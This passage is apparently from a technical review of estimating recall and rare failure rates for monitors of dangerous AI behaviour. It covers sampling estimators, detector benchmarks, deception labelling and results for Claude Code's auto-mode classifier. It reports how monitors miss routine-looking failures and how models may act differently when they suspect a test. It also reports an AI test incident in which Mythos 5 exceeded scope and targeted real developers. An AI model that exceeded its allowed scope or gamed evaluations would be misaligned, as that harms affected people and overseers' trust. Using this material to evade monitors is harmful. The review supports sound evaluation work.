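where c is the chance of selecting that case. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Averaged over all the samples the auditor could have drawn, it equals the true number of misses, whatever chances the auditor chose.

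People who check maps call this approach design-based assessment. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two maps made from satellite data. The producers of WorldCereal, a global crop map, checked its cropland layer against a probability sample, while the producers of a canopy-height map used their own test set.

Document reviewers use the method too. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoStop, a system that selects highly ranked documents more often, then uses the sampling weights to estimate how many relevant documents exist.

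The weights can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose an auditor divides the unflagged actions into two groups: the 9,911 with scores just below the threshold and the other 980,000. Eight of the ten misses are in the first group and two are in the second. The auditor labels the whole first group and a random sample of 2,000 actions from the second, so each sampled action has a weight of 490.

In 99.6% of such audits, the second sample contains neither of the two misses, and the auditor estimates 8 misses and a recall of 92%. In nearly all the rest, it contains one, which adds 490 to the estimated misses and lowers estimated recall to 15%. The estimates average 10 misses over many audits, but the auditor sees the result of only one audit.

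If the 2,000 labeled cases contain no failures, the second stratum could still contain about 1,470 misses, so recall could be as low as 6%. If they contain one failure, the 95% interval runs from about 12 misses to 2,700. The sensible response is to label more of the second stratum, rather than dismiss that failure as a fluke or take the estimate of 490 misses literally.

### Stratified sampling by score

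Dividing cases by score still helps, because misses are usually more common near the threshold. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how online platforms could use this to report recall. The act, a European Union law, requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it removed only a third of the toxic comments.

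Random sampling requires more labels as misses become rarer. They calculate that a platform needs 865 labels to estimate the share of misses among the visible comments to within 20% of its value if that share is 10%, about 9,500 if it is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

Their alternative uses a second classifier to sort the comments into strata by score. People label a random sample from each, and the estimate is

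m = Σ (N_h / N) m_h

where m_h is the share of misses in the sample from stratum h, N_h is the size of the stratum and N is the total. The variance of this estimate is lowest when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

N_h √[m_h(1 − m_h)]

Strata in which nearly all comments are harmless therefore need few labels for their size. Nobody knows m_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues first labelled a small pilot sample from each stratum to estimate it. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, which uses only labels assigned by people.

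The researchers tried this on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left visible. Stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal-advice forum. These recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. Moderators in the legal-advice forum also remove many comments for being off topic, so true recall there may be much lower.

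In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The reduction can be larger if the score separates misses well from the other cases. In the two-stratum example above, the best allocation would reduce the labels needed by a factor of about 3.5. Because the low-scoring stratum is so large, 83% of the remaining labels would still go there, even though it contains only two of the ten misses. The auditor couldn't find this allocation from a small pilot, which would almost certainly contain no misses from that stratum.

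### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to single cases. The auditor replaces each case's ordinary probability of being drawn, p(x), with a probability s(x) that is higher for cases that look like errors. The auditor weights each error found by p(x)/s(x), so an error drawn with ten times its ordinary probability counts as a tenth of an error.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this with strata. They divide the cases into groups, give each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it. With w_j for the share of cases in group j and n_j for its number of labels, the estimated error rate is

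Σ w_j × (1/n_j) Σ z(x) p_j(x)/s_j(x)

where z(x) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and p_j and s_j are the two probabilities within the group. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with random sampling, which is also roughly how many times more labels random sampling would need.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
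| Company records | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Company records | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The combination was usually best, but on the handwritten digits, a method that updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive did better. On the breast-cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

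When errors are this rare, even a gain of 6.3 leaves the estimate imprecise. It makes 500 labels as informative as about 3,200 random ones, which would contain about 14 errors, so the estimate would typically be off by more than a quarter. The experiments also measured the overall error rate, and most errors by a detector of rare failures are false alarms, which reviewers already see. To estimate recall, the auditor has to sample only unflagged cases and count only misses, which are far rarer than false alarms.

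All these methods work best when the detector's misses look suspicious by some other measure. A dangerous action that looks routine is unlikely to be selected and gets a large weight if it is. In a random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions, each one represents 330. If importance sampling makes a routine-looking failure 100 times less likely to appear, the auditor will probably never see it. If it does appear, it counts as 33,000 misses, and estimated recall falls below 0.3%. Mixing in some random draws limits the weights but reduces efficiency somewhat.

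### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The same calculation works for failures if two detectors run on the same cases and people check all their flags. If the first detector catches A failures, the second catches B, and C are in both sets, then

estimated failures = A × B / C

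The estimated recall of the first detector is C / B, the share of the second detector's catches that it also caught.

Suppose the second detector catches 60 of the 100 dangerous actions in the running example. If the two detectors' catches are independent, the first catches 90% of those 60, or 54. The estimate is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 failures, which matches the true number. If the second detector also flags 1% of harmless actions, reviewers have to check about 20,000 flags, compared with 132,000 labels in the random audit.

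The saving depends on the two detectors missing failures independently. An independent second detector would catch six of the ten failures that the first one missed. If the two tend to miss the same failures, as a labeller and a detector can, the second might catch only two. The first detector would then have caught 58 of the 60 failures that the second caught, which puts its estimated recall at 97% when its true recall is 90%. This dependence cannot be detected from the two sets of flags alone.

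Two detectors that use different information are therefore better than two language models with similar prompts. People can also serve as the second detector, as when OpenAI compared its monitor with employees' reports. But employees may also notice mainly the obvious failures.

With more than two detectors, an auditor can use Chao's estimator, which Bron and colleagues adapted for document review. They had several models propose documents and used the overlap between the proposals to decide when to stop reading. In its simplest form, the estimator adds a²/(2b) to the number of failures found, where a is the number that exactly one detector found and b is the number that exactly two found. If the detectors found 90 failures, with a = 12 and b = 18, the estimated total is 94.

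Chao's estimator allows some failures to be harder to find than others, but it then gives only a lower limit for the total. Although ecologists usually consider a low count cautious, underestimating the total number of failures overstates recall, which is the share of them that the detector caught.

### How often a language model misbehaves at all

An audit counts the failures in a fixed log. Developers may also want to know how often a language model will misbehave, which is the prevalence any detector will face. They can generate new outputs and count the failures, but measuring a rate of one in a million this way takes millions of outputs. Searching for failures doesn't give the rate either because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

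Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways to estimate how often random input text would make a model choose a particular token, or piece of text, as its next output. They used models small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

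The first approach was importance sampling, which changes the input text to make the token more likely, then reweights the results to match the original distribution. The second, activation extrapolation, works even if the event never occurs in the samples. Its main version splits each set of the model's internal activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 samples yield over four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

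Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two. Importance sampling depends on a search to find inputs that cause the event, and if the search fails, the estimate is likely to be zero. The two parts used in the extrapolation are uncorrelated, but the method assumes they are also independent, which is a stronger condition. Wu and Hilton still want more work on extrapolation because it might warn of the event even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

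### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A model's output to a given prompt is partly random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, and ask how large the highest elicitation probability will be among n prompts.

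They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that above some level the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher score falls in a straight line. If a and b are the slope and intercept of that line, the score of the worst prompt in n is about

−(ln n + b) / a

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

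Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of model and sample size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

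The forecast assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Clustering is also a problem if the ten highest scores all belong to variants of one prompt, because the line then describes how that one idea scales rather than how the worst of many ideas will.

### Reaching rare events in steps

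Another way to measure a small probability is to break it into larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only a model's answers. They applied it to answers that run on for far too long and to answers that repeat themselves. The steps are:

1. Generate 1,000 prompts at random and record how severe each answer is, for example by its length.
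2. Take the level that the worst 10% of answers reach.
3. Starting from those 100 prompts, make small random changes to generate 900 more whose answers also reach that level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the answers reach the level of interest.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed step by the share of the final set that reaches the level.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one answer that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

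Eshra and colleagues say that these figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use. They build each prompt from 40 tokens chosen through a second, "surrogate" model, so that they can sample exactly from the distribution of prompts. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

The method also needs a severity scale on which finding moderately bad answers helps find very bad ones. Answer length works as such a scale, but there may be none for database deletion if the prompts that cause it have little in common with those that cause milder damage. In four cases where the researchers could compare RARETRAP with direct sampling, the average estimates agreed. They did not validate the method for much rarer events.

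### Making a failure common and calculating back

Safety training makes failures rarer and therefore harder to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by steering a model towards harmful answers, then using importance weights to calculate how often the original model would give them. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) instead reverse the effect of the training.

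Their method, ALE, requires the model from both before and after training. At each step, it compares the two versions' probabilities for every possible next token, then shifts the earlier version's probabilities away from the trained version's by an amount α. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier model, and higher values make failures common.

ALE first runs a scan without labels to choose a suitable α*, at which failures are frequent but not yet almost certain. It then labels about 1,000 outputs at that setting. If P* is the share that are failures, the estimated rate at any other setting α is

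P(α) = P* exp[(α − α*)k]

where k is the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. ALE calculates k from the token probabilities of the failures it has sampled, so it doesn't need labels at a second setting.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures, or 12%. If the slope k were 1.6, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.6), or about one in 55,000. This rate is sensitive to small errors in k, and would be 2.4 times as high if k were 10% lower.

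Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, and 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three. They also calculated importance-sampling estimates from the same labels. These were usually closer than ALE's when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the original, but could be badly wrong when it did not. In one task, none of the programs that failed in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while ALE's was 1.3 times the true rate. In another task, a single heavily weighted failure made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high.

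ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line from α* down to the trained model, so it doesn't require examples of every form of failure. This assumption also fails sometimes, and ALE's worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. The tests covered short pieces of code from one model with fixed prompts. The direct count found at least five failures for every rate, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million outputs, the line would have to hold over a much longer distance, and checking it by counting would take hundreds of millions of outputs.

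## Tests of detectors for dangerous AI behaviour

Most tests of detectors for dangerous AI behaviour use staged failures. Researchers write these themselves, have language models write them, or provoke them by putting a model in a situation where it may misbehave. These methods produce thousands of cases, but the cases come from a few collections, each with its own format and subject matter. A detector can therefore learn to recognise those features instead of the dangerous behaviour.

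### Holding out a whole source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions planted in emails or other data that an agent reads. The harmless prompts include emails from the Enron archive and everyday questions.

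The detectors were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Fomin first tested them with fivefold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test data. Six of the datasets also had official test sets, with prompts that were new to the probe but came from the same sources as its training data. Finally, Fomin trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. (Two datasets with the same system prompt counted as one, which left 17.)

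With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the ROC area was 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test sets and 0.912 with a whole dataset held out. In other words, the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order in cross-validation, and 8.8% when the dataset was new. The drop was larger for two smaller models:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
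|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These averages hide large differences between datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, and the Llama probe's recall on these ranged from 43% to 99% when it had not been trained on them. On the dataset with 99% recall, a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the malicious prompts. If we treat the six as a random sample of possible sources, average recall on a new source is 73%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 95%. Fomin gives an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the ROC area, but this was calculated as if the prompts were independent, so it applies to these 17 datasets rather than to a new one.

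Part of the drop may come from pooling. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so they have no ROC area individually, and the overall figure combines scores from 17 probes, which may be on different scales. An operator with one fixed threshold would still miss attacks from a new source if they all scored low, so pooling makes little difference in that case.

Fomin then looked for evidence that the probes recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset, was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, knowing that a prompt came from it is enough to label the prompt.

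Of the 50 features with the most weight in the detector, 14 lost more than half of that weight or changed sign when Fomin removed one of the training datasets. These features were useful only when that dataset was included.

This shows that the detectors could use the source, but not that using it causes the gap. Deleting the 14 features changed the ROC area by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features made up for them. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, whereas deleting random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and none of seven standard remedies closed it. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a more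 even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, where knowing the dataset would not reveal the label. Some of the gap probably arises because new datasets contain different kinds of attack.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop with nine sources of jailbreak data. A gradient-boosted tree classifier that used word frequencies had a recall of 95.9% under a random split and 26.0% when five of the sources were new to the classifier. Most of the misses were confident, so sending only uncertain cases to a stronger detector would not have caught them.

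Majhi and colleagues' test set for new sources has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.985. The best model, a small language model called Mamba-130M, scored 0.981 with a recall of 97.5%. It flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, as calculated from its accuracy and precision. Majhi and colleagues believe the model can tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, and it is better than guessing, but a false-positive rate of about 40% is too high for practical use.

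### The labelling problem for deception

People can usually tell whether a prompt is malicious by reading it, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

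One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead her. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the situation and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model had a plan.

Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. MASK, a test of honesty, gives a model a fictional situation and a reason to lie. In one case the model is a secret agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named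 an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor who says false things on stage without deceiving the audience.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it believed the claim. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen, though a simple labelling rule would count the statement as a lie.

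Such ambiguities can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose a test has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 30 are strategic deception and 70 are role-play. A detector that catches all the strategic deception and ignores role-play has a measured recall of 30%. A detector that catches all the role-play scores 70%, even if it misses all the strategic deception it is meant to find. Rechecking the labels would not help, because a second reader would face the same ambiguity.

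Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intention, as Kretschmar and colleagues did in 2025. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line in a role-play counts. Another is to fine-tune a model to hold a chosen belief and then lie about it, but researchers also have to check that the model holds that belief.

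Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear. But deception that the model plans without writing it down is labelled honest, so the test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of words about deception. Smith and colleagues accepted such labels for the models of 2025, which struggled to plan anything complicated without writing it out. Newer models may be less limited in this way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

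The fourth workaround is to study agents carrying out tasks, whose actions can contradict what they say. This gives better evidence of belief than conversation does, but realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations for an agent's behaviour. The last workaround is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this has worked without some confirmed examples of strategic deception, though they don't say that it will fail.

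The argument is convincing for detectors of intent, but it doesn't apply to every detector of dangerous behaviour. A tester can label a database deletion from the log without knowing what the agent believed. A developer who needs to measure recall now may therefore do better to define the failure by its effects, though the result will provide little evidence about strategic deception.

### Failures provoked in a test

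Even a correctly labelled failure may be unrepresentative if the model suspected it was being tested. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model would presumably have less reason to suspect this in ordinary work.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower a detector's measured recall. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may misbehave more openly, which makes its failures easier to catch. It may also mention the test in its reasoning, and a detector trained on such reasoning could learn to look for those remarks. If the model instead behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it will fail only in the cases it finds most realistic, and these may be harder to catch than the average real failure.

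Suppose a benchmark has 500 provoked failures, and the model voiced suspicion of a test in 96% of them. That leaves only 20 failures without voiced suspicion. If the detector catches all 20, its miss rate on such failures could still be as high as 14%, even if the estimate from all 500 failures is much lower.

The 96% measures suspicion, not a change in behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic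 and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a follow-up to an incident at AISI.

Nobody had planned the failures in that incident. AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated network, and it had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the seven models tested took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, all within 10 of the 122 runs. A tester who used these actions to measure a detector's recall would therefore have at most about ten independent failures.

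These failures are more natural than those in a benchmark, but they still have the problem. The agent reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but it seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise.

AISI has also used unplanned failures to test a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. Its staff found real examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how many the monitor misses. AISI sensibly treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Examples found by hand are probably the more obvious ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than the estimate.

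### Three benchmarks compared

Three benchmarks handle rarity and clustering differently. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors of other models' work. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests classifiers that check a coding agent's actions before they run. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tests a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms.

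| Benchmark | Failures | Harmless cases | Rarity | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,505 | 1,505 | Separate miss and false-alarm rates | Tests on types of failure absent from training |
| Beno | 768 | 252 | Separate miss and interruption rates | Keeps families whole in the split and the bootstrap |
| Tuzhykov | 1,179 | 1,153 | Precision at 1%, 5% and 10% prevalence | Small control set from another text generator |

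AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each failure with a harmless response to the same task, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising the task. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues kept a wrong answer only if the same model had answered correctly before they added a misleading hint. For specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, two experts had to agree that the response was a failure. Excluding disputed cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes failures that a monitor would find hard.

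Across 22 monitor models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54), so some of the differences between them reflect how readily they flag.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on one type of failure and tested it on others, which amounts to a grouped test. Training on insecure code cut the model's miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all the available data raised that rate to 70%.

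Reporting the two rates separately avoids the misleading precision of a test set that is half failures, but the test is still too small for rare failures. A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 1,505 harmless cases could still have a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In the running example, the false-positive rate must be about 0.009% for half of the flags to be real.

Beno deals with clustering more thoroughly. Language models wrote and labelled 2,643 agent actions in 106 families. Each family contains 18 to 32 variants of one scenario, such as cleaning up a code repository or messaging a colleague. Beno kept each family whole, putting 62 in a development set and 44 in a test set, and calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap over families. The classifiers judge each action against 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". Beno's company built the system that applies the rules.

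One classifier, Jev 1.14, wrongly interrupted 77 of the 252 harmless test actions (30.6%) when it received only a one-sentence definition of each rule. When the rules also included examples and counterexamples, it interrupted 12 (4.8%), and recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. The interruption rate fell by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 40.8). Treating the 252 actions as independent would have given a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points instead of 14. The actions therefore provide about as much information as 40 to 60 independent ones, which is close to the number of families they belong to.

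The benchmark also shows that the false-positive rate per rule is not enough to calculate how often harmless actions are interrupted, which is what users notice. With the examples, Jev's false-positive rate per rule was 0.83%, but each action goes through 23 rules and any one of them can interrupt it. If false alarms were independent and equally common for all actions, 17% of harmless actions would be interrupted. The actual figure was only 4.8%, possibly because false alarms tend to occur together or because many fall on actions that are hazardous under another rule.

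Beno had seen results on the test families before running some of the later comparisons, so Beno also reports results on 16 newly written families. Jev's recall on these was 95.6%, a miss rate of 4.4% compared with 1.8% on the original test families. Beno warns that the interruption rates don't estimate the burden in real use, because all the cases are synthetic and many harmless ones were designed to look hazardous. Some of the "hazards" also aren't rare, since messaging another person counts as one and some agents may do that often.

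### Precision at one failure in 10,000

Of the three, only Tuzhykov converts the results to lower prevalences. Tuzhykov tested Tuteliq Detect, a service meant for platforms with young users, in a study commissioned by a company that the vendor had engaged. On English messages, the service's recall ranged from 84.9% to 94.1% across six kinds of harm, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 4.3%.

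For three of the six, including payment fraud, the service raised no false alarm on 115 to 118 harmless messages, so the ordinary conversion would give a precision of 100% at any prevalence. Tuzhykov avoids this by using the lower end of the 95% interval for recall and the upper end for the false-positive rate. These are 77.4% and 3.2% for payment fraud, and 86.4% and 9.6% for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). The last row of the table extends the calculation to the prevalence in the running example.

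| Prevalence | Payment fraud, lower bound | Social engineering, lower bound | Social engineering, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7% | 49.9% | 71% |
| 5% | 55.7% | 32.1% | 53% |
| 1% | 19.5% | 8.3% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.09% | 0.21% |

For payment fraud at 0.01%, the bound is

0.0001 × 0.774 / (0.0001 × 0.774 + 0.9999 × 0.032) = 0.0024

or one real case in about 410 flags. The test is therefore compatible with any precision from 0.24% to 100%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same data narrow it to between 73% and 100%. A benchmark can be large enough for common harms and still provide almost no information about precision for rare ones.

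Most of the harmless messages, such as genuine warnings from a bank, resemble harmful ones, so precision in ordinary traffic may be higher than these bounds suggest. Tuzhykov adds that the figures could be too optimistic for a platform whose users talk mainly about money or dating.

The intervals may be too narrow because some cases are edited versions of others and many were generated in batches of five, a limitation noted in the study. Recall also varied with the model that wrote the messages. Over all languages, it was 93.6% for Claude and 89.5% for Gemini, which together produced nearly all the cases. On a small English control set written by Qwen, the service caught 19 of 28 harmful messages, or 67.9% (interval 49% to 82%). One control generator is too few to estimate how much recall would vary across others, or on messages written by people.

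More harmless messages would narrow the range for precision. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a recall of 84.9%, half of the payment-fraud flags would be real if the false-positive rate were about 0.0085%. To support that rate by the rule of three, the service would have to process about 35,000 independent harmless messages without a false alarm, roughly 300 times as many as in the test. A platform could take them from its own traffic. A random sample of that size would contain about three or four harmful messages, so reviewers would have to check the flagged messages, but they could estimate the false-positive rate without reading the rest.

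## What monitoring of AI systems in use has shown

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has the most detailed public record of any that checks AI agents during ordinary work. With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead, so a dangerous action that it misses goes ahead. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026.

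Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, always go ahead. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks only the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage processes the same text and reasons before deciding. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, or the contents of web pages and files, which could include planted instructions.

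The table shows Anthropic's first results. The synthetic cases are attempts to send private data out.

| | False-positive rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 100 in a million actions were dangerous, as in the running example, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. The full classifier would catch 83 of the 100 and raise about 4,000 false alarms, for a precision of 2%. This low precision is tolerable because a false alarm rarely takes up a person's time. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, and Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

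The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52. Wilson's interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30% if the 52 actions are independent, but some may come from the same session, which could make the uncertainty larger. The first stage's 6.6% can't come from a single run, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but that would not add dangerous actions to the sample.

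Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 actions and used them to compare versions of the classifier's input, so the true miss rate could be higher even for actions of the same kind. The false-positive rate is ambiguous because most actions in Claude Code never reach the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 include them. If they do, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it evaluates.

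### Where the 52 actions came from

Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. There could be many, since users approve 93% of the prompts they see.

A later study by Anthropic, published in August 2026, gives an idea of how much this matters. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. We can work out the rest of the table from these figures:

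| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 12.1% |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 11.0% |

If Anthropic had built a test set only from the commands that people refused, it would have measured a miss rate of about 4% instead of 11%. The sample of 52 real actions probably has a similar bias, though perhaps a smaller one, because some of the actions came from later flags.

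Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the 1,053 testers saw. If all 1,053 were independent, the interval for auto mode's recall would run from 87% to 91%. If there were only 20 commands and auto mode always treated the same command the same way, the interval would run from about 69% to 97%. The correct interval is probably between these two, because the classifier also sees the user's earlier messages, which differ between sessions.

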